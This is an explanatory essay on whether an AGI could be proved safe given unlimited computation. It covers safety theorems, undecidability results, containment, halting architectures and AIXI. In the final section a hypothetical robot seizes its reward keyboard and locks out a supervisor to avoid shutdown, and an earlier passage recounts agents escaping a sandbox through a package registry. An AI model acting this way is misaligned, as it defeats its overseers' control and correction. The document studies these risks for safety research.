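# Can a provably safe AGI be designed given unlimited computation? Proof-based safety and its limits

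## The question and the parts of a safety proof

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, across many fields. Such a machine is provably safe only if someone has defined mathematically what the machine is, what surroundings it may meet and what counts as safe behaviour, and has proved that it behaves safely in all of those surroundings. A good record in tests is not enough. Engineers have such proofs for smaller systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that the code does what a formal specification requires, so users have strong grounds to expect that it won't crash or carry out unsafe operations. Nobody has such a proof for an AGI. One obvious obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since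 proofs about large programs are hard to find and checking every possible case would take longer than any computer could run.

Could someone with unlimited computing power and memory write an AGI and prove it safe? Nobody expects to own such a computer, but the question is meant to separate the difficulties that a faster machine would remove from those that would remain.

### The chess precedent

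People who find the question useful usually point to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that passed for a chess-playing automaton. He correctly concluded that it hid a human player, but he also argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play the game. He reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine is determined by the one before, whereas after a few moves of chess "no step is certain" (reprinted in History of Information). Even if the automaton's own moves followed a fixed rule, Poe argued, its opponent's free choices would keep disrupting them.

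Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a program that would play perfectly. The program lists every legal move from the present position, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the endings, marking each position as won, drawn or lost, to find the best move. This removes Poe's problem with the opponent, because the program has an answer to every possible move and doesn't need to predict which one the opponent will choose.

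Shannon also calculated that, with about thirty legal moves in a typical position, one move by White and one by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So in the same paper he turned to rough scores for positions and shallower searches. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki entry on this style of thought experiment, identifies several new basic ideas from the years in between, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

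The entry concludes that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation are confused about what the work consists of. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, built a research programme on this idea. Its 2015 post *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Brute force works well enough when something outside the computer supplies a score. The program tries every hypothesis, up to some size, about where the scores come from, and picks the actions that the hypotheses that fit the data link to high scores. But nothing outside the computer supplies a score for diamond. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count them, and MIRI knew of no method for doing that, even with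 unlimited computation.

Part of the lesson is close to a tautology. A program that runs on a real computer also runs on a bigger one, so anyone without a solution for the bigger one has none for the real one either. The further claim, that theory should come before the machine, is weaker. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, concede that application has preceded theory in many cases, but reply that some theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes kill people. A commenter in the online discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected that safety and capability must develop together and that even a primitive prototype helps enormously in thinking about safety. The reply was that having a computer does make a chess program easier to write, but that Shannon's theory was still great progress over what Poe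 knew. This shows that theory helps, but not that it must come first, and builders of neural networks have since made a great deal of progress without much theory. The lesson holds up better for proofs, because although trial and error may produce a capable machine that nobody understands, it cannot produce a proof of a property that nobody has stated.

The method can go wrong in three ways. Nobody can run the code, so errors take longer to find. Assuming unlimited computation can also remove what made the problem hard. For example, an agent that wants to build a successor (a new agent, or a modified version of itself) needs to be sure how the successor will behave. An agent with enough computation to simulate the successor exactly can do this easily, but it is then larger than the successor, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable as its maker. Finally, the analysis can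 name the hard part without explaining how to compute it. *Unbounded analysis* describes an imaginary philosopher who says that a chess machine should evaluate the "ideal goodness" of each move and represents this quantity with a Greek letter, but never explains how to compute it. The remedy is to try to write the program, at least in outline, without calling any undefined routine. Defining safe AI as AI that always takes the safest action fails this test, because the definition doesn't specify how to compute which action is safest.

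Many of these thought experiments also assume that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, that the world doesn't change while it thinks, or that it interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs. Unlimited computation doesn't justify any of these assumptions. This is easy to miss in chess, because the rules specify everything that can happen and define winning exactly, whereas an AGI's designers have no complete list of possible events and no exact definition of success.

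### The form of a safety theorem

A safety theorem is a proved statement of the following form:

**For every world W in the model M, system S running in W satisfies φ.**

In symbols, the theorem is ∀W ∈ M: S[W] ⊨ φ, where ⊨ means "satisfies". S is an exact description of the system. M is the world model, the set of environments over which the theorem holds, and each W in it is one complete way the surroundings could behave. The specification φ formally states what counts as safe behaviour. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list the same three inputs for formal verification in general. Given these, a verifier returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Older notation often left out the environment; *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers add it to make their assumptions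 explicit.

A lift controller, for example, must ensure that the cabin never moves with its doors open. At any moment the doors are open or closed and the motor is running or stopped. S is a program with four rules: it may start the motor if the doors are closed, stop the motor at any time, open the doors if the motor is stopped, and close the doors at any time. W is one history of everything outside the program, such as who presses which button and how long somebody stands in the doorway. M contains all such histories, including endless ones. φ is the condition that the doors are never open while the motor runs.

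M allows infinitely many rides, so no finite list of test rides can cover them all. The proof instead uses an invariant, which *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes as a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Here the condition in φ can serve as the invariant. It holds at the start because the doors are closed and the motor is stopped. Starting the motor requires closed doors and leaves them closed. Opening the doors requires a stopped motor and leaves it stopped. The remaining rules stop the motor or close the doors, so they cannot produce a running motor with open doors. By induction on the number of steps, that combination never occurs, whatever passengers press and however long the lift runs.

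The guarantee can fail even if every line of the proof is correct. If the door sensor sticks and reports open doors as closed, the cabin can move with its doors open. The theorem remains true because M contained only worlds in which the sensor works. Or suppose a passenger forces the doors open between floors. An engineer can expand M to include worlds where this happens, but the theorem is then false, because the cabin is moving with open doors at that instant and no rule in the program prevented it. Expanding M makes the theorem stronger, but fewer systems satisfy it.

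The specification has gaps too. A lift that never moves satisfies φ. *An introduction to model checking* (2008) distinguishes safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens, such as every request being served). An AGI that does nothing is safe in the same sense as the motionless lift, so a useful theorem also needs some guarantee of competence. φ also allows the third-floor doors to open while the cabin is at the first floor, which anyone asking for a safe lift would want to rule out.

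All three inputs for the lift fit on a page. Seshia and colleagues explain why this is hard to do for AI systems. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter, and a model that allows for too much behaviour produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. It is also unclear how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. And S changes as it learns. For the recognition problem, they propose specifying the whole car instead of the module, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This simplifies the specification, but it works because "distance" already has a formal meaning, which "harm" does not.

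Every formal proof is a proof in some theory, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step follows those rules, and its trusted core is called the kernel. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees anything about a deployed machine: the checker accepts only genuine proofs, the theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the machine as deployed. The proof establishes none of these conditions. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not show to be right.

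### Grades of unlimited computation

"Unlimited" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result that holds for one can fail for another.

The mildest form of unlimited computation is a finite computer as large as anyone likes. This is enough for Shannon's search and for verifying a finite machine, since a computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a large enough checker can visit every state that the machine can reach. Kang and Kim point out that nobody can do this for a real machine with billions of bits, but the thought experiment allows it. If M is also finite, and φ is a condition that a program can test, the same computer can test every possible controller up to a given size in every world and print one that passes, if any does. Searching for a safe system is then no longer difficult, but someone still has to write down M and φ, and the computer doesn't help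 with that.

An unbounded Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, with unlimited memory and running time. It can go through all the proofs in a theory one by one, so it will find a proof of safety if the theory contains one. If there is none, the search never ends, and no one can tell from its progress that it isn't about to succeed.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly says whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. A machine that has one is a hypercomputer. It could be used to check φ by writing a program that searches for a violation and stops on finding one, then asking the oracle whether that program stops. The Arbital wiki entry *Hypercomputer* adds that oracles form a hierarchy, in which a stronger, level-2 oracle is needed to determine whether programs that use a halting oracle stop. The entry rates it exceptionally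 unlikely that the physical universe contains any such device. Theorists still use them, partly because AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal agent that plans optimally over all computable environments, needs one, and partly because proofs about two agents become easy when one is assumed to be able to compute what the other will do.

### Kinds of guarantee

The theorem about the lift is absolute because it rules out a violation at any time in every world of M. A probabilistic theorem instead bounds the chance of a violation. If the door sensor gives a false reading on one trip in a billion, a lift that makes 200,000 trips a year has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of moving with open doors in that year. The arithmetic is certain, but the one-in-a-billion rate is part of the world model, and somebody had to measure or guess it. Seshia and colleagues note that many guarantees in machine learning are probabilistic,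 so proofs about systems that learn will often be probabilistic too.

Some theorems bound the probability of a violation in each world separately, while others bound only the average across worlds, weighted by how likely the designer thinks each world is. An average of one in a thousand still allows for a world where a violation is certain, provided the designer gave that world a weight of at most one in a thousand. If the designer has misjudged the weights, that world may be the actual one.

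An asymptotic theorem shows that, in the long run, a learning system's error rate tends to zero or its behaviour approaches the best possible. It sets no limit on what happens in the first year, or even the first thousand years. Early errors hardly matter in a spam filter, but they may be the most serious ones an AGI makes. In the standard definition of a safety property, which Kang and Kim take from the computer scientists Alpern and Schneider, a violation cannot be remedied.

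### Who claims what

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They reason that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, so even an untrusted AI could be used to find them. Although they do not assume unlimited computation, they expect AI to become so good at finding proofs that limited computing power will no longer matter. This is one reason the question of what unlimited computation would allow is relevant to their plan.

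MIRI made a more modest use of the assumption of unlimited computation, which was to identify what nobody yet understood. *MIRI's Approach* states explicitly that the goal was never to run the resulting algorithms. MIRI's priorities have since changed. A March 2026 copy of its *Research* page says it now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

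Others think the goal is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the word "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents, and published a survey of impossibility results in AI in 2023. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits him with the term and argues that no advance in engineering will produce an AGI that is both truly general and persistently certifiable as safe by an algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, however, that one fixed system can be verified at one moment. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is similarly limited, as the word "every" in its title indicates. Kang and Kim argue that undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe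 and unsafe, and that it is a mistake to think it also rules out proofs about a particular program.

The two camps therefore contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro need only one system with a proof, and they can design it to make the proof easy. The impossibility results apply to methods that must work on any system they are given, or on whatever a system turns itself into. The camps still disagree about whether any system general enough to count as an AGI can have such a proof, and whether anyone could write a trustworthy M and φ for it.

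## Deciding whether a program is safe

Most impossibility results about verifying AI rest on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. The problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. It is unsolvable in the sense that no single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and input.

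Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on H's speed or memory, so an unbounded Turing machine cannot solve the problem either.

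In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to properties of the function it computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. The theorem doesn't quite cover safety either, because two programs can compute the same function while only one sends an email along the way. For this reason Kang and Kim derive the undecidability of safety directly from the halting problem.

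### From halting to harm

The derivation needs one program that does harm; call it Q. Given any machine M, an engineer can write a program P that works in two stages:

1. P simulates M step by step, without touching anything outside the computer.
2. If the simulated M stops, P runs Q.

If M halts, P reaches the second stage and does harm. Otherwise, P stays in the first stage forever and harms nobody. Writing P from M is mechanical, so a procedure that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

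Kang and Kim state two conditions for the reduction to work. First, some program must violate the specification, since otherwise every program is safe and the question is trivial. Second, running a simulation before Q must neither cause a violation nor prevent the one that Q would cause afterwards. A specification that counts only harm within the first million steps fails the second condition, because a long simulation delays Q until after the deadline. This version of safety is decidable, because a program can read at most a million symbols of input in a million steps, so a finite number of test runs covers every case. The question becomes undecidable when the guarantee has no time limit.

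### All runs and one run

Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, violates the specification within s steps. Anyone can check this for a particular x and s by running P for s steps. The two possible verdicts on P then have different forms:

- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s). There is an input and a number of steps that produce a violation.
- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). No input produces a violation after any number of steps.

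Logicians call the first form Σ₁ and the second Π₁. The letters come from an old notation that wrote "there is" as a sum and "for all" as a product, and the 1 means that all the unbounded quantifiers are of the same kind. A true Σ₁ statement has a finite witness, here an input and a number of steps that anyone can replay. Replaying runs can't confirm a Π₁ statement in this way, because each run covers only one case.

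Kang and Kim illustrate the difference with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment in which its agents were working, but each successful test was only one case in which nothing got out. The agents needed just one way out, and they found it through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

Kang and Kim prove that every computable search for violations with a computable rule for giving up wrongly clears infinitely many unsafe programs, however clever the AI that runs it. Finding no violation therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is safe. If the search wrongly cleared only finitely many programs, a programmer could list them in a table, and the search and the table together would decide safety for every program, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't identify the wrongly cleared programs,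 however. They may all be contrived ones that no engineer would write, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the search is wrong about any particular system.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reduction to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a procedure, Harm(R, D), that would determine whether a program R will harm humans when given the state of the world, D, as input. A second procedure, Control(R, D), would block R if the answer is yes and let it run otherwise. The reduction shows that no procedure can compute Harm for every R and D, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is incomputable.

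That is a theorem about the class of all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Even with these assumptions, the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that contains every such machine. They acknowledge in their glossary that undecidability doesn't make every individual program unpredictable.

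The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected on these grounds in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response gives the example of an entirely predictable program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

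Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that we can't expect a machine restricted in this way to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a reasonable objection to CSER's last suggestion, since a useful general assistant will often need to write and run code. But a system that runs arbitrary code can still be provably safe if the code cannot cause harm.

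Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly, requiring a control strategy to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious controller could block everything that doesn't come with a proof of safety. Assuming the proofs are sound, it would never let a harmful program through, and it would fail the definition only because it also blocks some harmless programs. So although they conclude that the best case is a small but positive error rate, all of the errors can be harmless programs that the controller blocks.

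Even very small programs can be hard to judge. The preprint version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), uses busy beavers as an example. Of all the machines with a given number of states that start with a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on its tape. In 2016 nobody was certain which five-state machine this was, because about forty others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. A volunteer project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases with proofs in 2024, although there is still no general method for deciding whether a machine stops.

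### A program designed with its proof

The following program runs arbitrary code and is provably safe. It controls an account, and the specification is that it never pays out more than 100 euros in total.

1. Set the running total to 0.
2. Run M, which may be any program at all, until it proposes to pay some positive whole number of euros.
3. If the running total plus the proposed amount is at most 100, pay the amount and add it to the total. Otherwise do nothing.
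4. Return to step 2.

M can propose payments but has no other access to the account or the total. As with the lift, the proof uses an invariant: the running total equals the amount paid so far, and it is at most 100. The invariant holds at the start because both numbers are zero. Step 2 changes neither number. Step 3, taken as a single operation, changes both by the same amount, and only when the new total is at most 100. By induction, the program never overspends, whatever M proposes and however long the program runs.

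Other questions about this program remain undecidable. For example, no procedure can tell, for every M, whether the program will ever pay anything, because M could simulate another machine and propose a payment only if that machine halts. The safety proof relies only on three facts about the code around M, so the limit would hold even if M were an AGI.

The hard part is now justifying the assumption that M has no other way to spend money. Kang and Kim make the same point about sandboxes, which block forbidden actions instead of proving that the program inside is safe. A sandbox can only block what passes through it. If engineers cannot list all the ways out, the claim that the sandbox covers them all is itself a Π₁ statement that someone has to prove. A spending limit is also unusually easy to write down. The same design would work for harm in general only if step 3 could test whether a proposed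 action is harmful.

### Safe programs without a proof

Not every safe program can be proved safe in a given theory. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and proves no false statements about safety. To judge a program P, a computer could alternate between searching for a proof in T that P is safe and searching P's runs for a violation. If either search succeeds, the question is settled. If every safe program had a safety proof in T, one of the searches would always succeed, and the computer could decide safety for every program. Since that is impossible, some safe programs have no such proof. This is a form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

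For example, a program might search through all the proofs in T and do harm only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, no such proof exists and the program is safe. But proving in T that the program is safe would amount to proving in T that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove this program safe, but the same construction then yields another program that the stronger theory cannot prove safe.

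Gumbau Mezquita argues from Gödel's theorem that any theory adequate for reasoning about an AGI must include arithmetic, so a verifier that uses such a theory will fail to prove that some safe programs are safe. This is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular AGI design is one of those programs. A designer who finds no proof for one design can try another. Whether every sufficiently capable design would lack a proof depends on the specification. For the spending limit, at least one such design would have a proof.

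In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is high for a long string of random digits and low for a long string of zeros. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI as a string x containing the input, the output and a policy, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that if T is a sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, then for all large enough n, T cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x.

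To see why, suppose T contained such proofs for arbitrarily large n. A program could search the proofs in T until it found one for a given n, then print the x that the proof is about. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, which take about log n bits, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. But T proves that no program that short can print x, and this one does, which contradicts the soundness of T.

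This argument is valid, but it doesn't support Hasan's broader conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. The obstacle to proof is the clause K(x) > n, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that theories cannot prove statements of this kind beyond some threshold. Proving that an interaction complies with a policy doesn't require proving that it is complex. Suppose a car's policy is that the output must be "brake". The input could be a million random bits from a camera, which makes the interaction extremely complex, but a verifier only has to check that the output is "brake". Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but if the broader conclusion were true, some compliant outputs could have no proof that a fixed verifier would accept.

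### Machines that always halt

The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, so one response is to build only programs that halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can verify every possible AI, and propose giving the AI an architecture that guarantees it halts. They assume someone has written a judge function J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. Their main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on each one and apply J to the output.

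From this they conclude that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its alignment and its other properties decidable. But the example also limits the length of the input, which makes the number of possible inputs finite, and without that limit the conclusion is false. Consider a program that receives a number n, simulates a machine M for n steps, and gives an unacceptable output if M has stopped by then and an acceptable one if it hasn't. This program halts on every input. It gives an unacceptable output for some n exactly when M halts, so deciding whether all its outputs are acceptable would solve the halting problem.

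Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that avoids this problem. The system applies J to each output before releasing it, and if J returns false, it instead releases a fixed output that J accepts. This works for any model that halts, even with infinitely many possible inputs, without anyone analysing the model. It is the same idea as the spending limit, and it also depends on somebody being able to write the test.

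The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as language models do when they work as agents. The loop may never end, so J may never receive a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest either stopping the system after a fixed number of steps or subtracting a growing time penalty from its utility function. The step limit works whatever the model's goal, but the penalty guarantees halting only if the system maximises the utility function its designers intended, which is the kind of claim the paper set out to verify.

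Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Such sentences can express that all objects or some objects stand in a given relation. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer with a particular amount of memory.

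The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, a logician can write a sentence describing a grid that records a run of M from its first step to the step where it halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures, it would eventually list the negation for each machine that never halts, and simulation would eventually identify each machine that does halt. Running both together would solve the halting problem.

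Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a computer can check any one finite structure, but argues that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. The theorem supports this only for an algorithm that must handle every sentence. It doesn't rule out a proof that one particular design is safe on every configuration. The spending limit, for example, holds however much memory M has. The argument for requiring a guarantee for all configurations is that a self-modifying AGI might turn into any of them, but self-modification raises separate questions about how one version can guarantee the behaviour of the next.

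A second part of the reply concerns how much computation verification takes. Even for one finite structure, checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be at once sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time). With unlimited computation, tractability no longer matters, and a verifier for a fixed finite system can be both sound and complete.

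### Finite machines

A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A checker can start with a list of the machine's initial states, add every state the machine can reach in one step from a listed state under any input, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The process must end because the number of states is finite. If the specification forbids certain states, the machine is safe exactly when none of them is on the final list.

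Turing's argument doesn't apply here because it needs a program that can run its own checker and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. As Melo and colleagues note, checking a finite computer in this way takes a much larger one. A program on the smaller computer therefore can't run the checker. At 10¹⁸ states per second, going through all the states of the 300-bit machine would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years, but a large enough finite computer would remove this obstacle.

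The world model has to be limited too. A Turing machine is a finite controller attached to an endless tape, and a controller with far fewer than 300 bits can run any program with such a tape. If the world model allows the machine to store unlimited data in its surroundings and read it later, the machine and its surroundings can together act as a Turing machine, and the general question is undecidable again.

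Because no such list is practical for a real computer, Kang and Kim treat its safety as a Π₁ statement, even though it is strictly a finite question. Proving safety with an invariant doesn't require the list, so the proof of the spending limit is the same whether the limit is 100 or 2³⁰⁰ euros. For large neural networks, finding and checking such an invariant can take a great deal of computation.

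### What a halting oracle would settle

A halting oracle can settle every Π₁ safety question about ordinary programs by determining whether a search for violations ever stops. This includes questions about safe programs whose safety can't be proved in T, such as the program that searches T for a contradiction. But the oracle only answers yes or no, without producing a proof that anyone else could check.

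The oracle cannot be used to determine, for every agent that uses the same oracle, whether that agent is safe. If a checker built on the oracle could do this, an agent could run the checker on itself and do harm exactly when the checker classifies it as safe. This is Turing's argument with both programs one level more powerful, so checking every such agent requires a level-2 oracle. The limit matters for AIXI, which needs an oracle, but it applies only to a checker that must work for every agent of this kind. The proof of the spending limit still works if M uses an oracle.

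The oracle also can't decide some properties of ordinary programs, because these properties alternate between "for all" and "there is". One example is the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer, which has the form ∀x ∃s. The oracle can determine whether any single request gets an answer. To check all of them, a program would have to use the oracle on each request in turn and stop if it found one that never gets an answer. Because that program uses an oracle, deciding whether it stops takes a level-2 oracle in general. A reliable off switch can be harder still to verify, because at every moment there must be some command after which the machine never acts again. This requirement has the form ∀∃∀ and can require a level-3 oracle if the procedure has to work for every program, although a designer may be able to prove it for one particular machine without any oracle.

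## What an agent with unlimited computation would do

The proof of the spending limit holds for any program M, however M chooses its actions. But a proof about an agent that can do more than propose payments has to start from an exact description of that agent. The best-known description of a general agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them and plans ahead. A single equation determines every action it takes.

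### Predicting with every program

AIXI's method of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Let U be a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of bits x the probability

**Prior(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that make U print a string starting with x.**

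Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Suppose the data so far are 01 repeated 500 times. A 100-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 110-bit program prints 500 copies of 01 and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out. Bayesian updating here removes all weight from programs that contradict the data and preserves the relative weights of the others. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps some weight.

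Solomonoff's method learns quickly when the data come from a computable probability distribution. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on its errors in this case. If a predictor that already knows the distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus an amount proportional to √E.

### Planning over every future

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI chooses its action as follows:

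**aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−|q|)**

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The final sum gives the weight of one complete history. It covers every program q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, meaning that q prints exactly these percepts when it reads these actions. The percepts before step t are the ones AIXI has received, so programs that print different percepts for those steps contribute nothing.

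The equation is easiest to read from right to left. It multiplies the total future reward in a history by the history's weight. Σ[eₘ] adds up the results for every possible last percept, and max[aₘ] takes the highest of these sums across the possible last actions. The equation repeats these two operations for each earlier step back to the present, where arg max returns the best action rather than its value. Shannon's chess program searches in the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible percepts.

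With two actions and two percepts, 100 steps allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ histories, and a large enough finite computer could go through them all. The sum over q is harder because it covers infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without printing the next percept, and no Turing machine can always tell which ones.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable no matter which universal machine defines it. Suppose a computer could run AIXI. Then some program could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 until the agent does something AIXI would not do, and a reward of 1 forever after. In this environment AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. But the environment is a program with some fixed weight w, so deviating would be worth at least w. Eventually AIXI would have to deviate from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

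An unbounded Turing machine can still approach a slightly weaker agent whose expected reward is always within some small ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter show that, for a finite lifetime, such an agent is limit computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. A halting oracle would give the answer directly. Choosing the exact optimum is harder because two actions may have equal values, and approximating the values isn't enough to confirm a tie. A level-2 oracle is enough to make the exact choice. For an infinite lifetime, under Hutter's original definition, even the ε version isn't limit computable with some universal machines. AIXItl, a version with time and length limits, runs on a finite computer.

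### What the optimality proofs cover

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. In one sense AIXI is optimal by definition, since no agent has a higher expected reward under the Solomonoff weights.

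This theorem proves the wrong φ for safety. It concerns only the reward, a number that arrives through a channel, and the equation has no term for harm. The guarantee is also only an average over environments, so it allows disasters in some of them. Suppose a cautious plan earns 90 in every environment, while a risky plan earns 100 in environments with 99% of the weight and destroys everything in the rest, earning 0. The risky plan has an expected reward of 99, so AIXI chooses it. Because rewards never fall below 0, destroying everything reduces the total reward no more than a run of steps with zero reward would.

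The learning results don't close this gap, because they show that AIXI comes to predict the consequences of its own behaviour correctly. An agent that predicts correctly and plans perfectly will get as much reward as it can, which helps people only if the reward keeps matching what they want.

### Seizing the reward signal

Suppose AIXI controls a robot for 100 steps and a supervisor types in a reward after each one. Doing the task well earns 0.8 a step, or 80 in total. The robot could instead spend 10 steps reaching the keyboard, earning nothing, and then enter a reward of 1.0 for each of the remaining 90 steps. That earns 90 in total, so AIXI takes the keyboard. This is reward takeover, in which an agent seizes control of the signal it is built to maximise instead of doing the intended task.

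The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Takeover yields more reward than the task whenever it takes fewer than 20 steps. If it succeeds only nine times in ten and yields nothing otherwise, its expected reward is 81, still more than the task's 80. If the supervisor would shut the robot down on seeing it at the keyboard, the robot can spend five more steps locking the supervisor out and still get 85. Shortening the robot's lifetime does help, because the task yields more reward when the lifetime is under 50 steps. But a shorter lifetime also rules out long tasks, and a quicker route to the keyboard would lower the 50-step threshold.

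More computation makes takeover more likely, because a weaker planner might never find the plan. Past experience gives the agent no evidence against the plan, because "the reward is the supervisor's opinion" and "the reward is whatever the keyboard sends" predict the same data as long as the supervisor types honestly. AIXI gives weight to both hypotheses and works out what each implies about taking the keyboard. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early version of this argument about AIXI.

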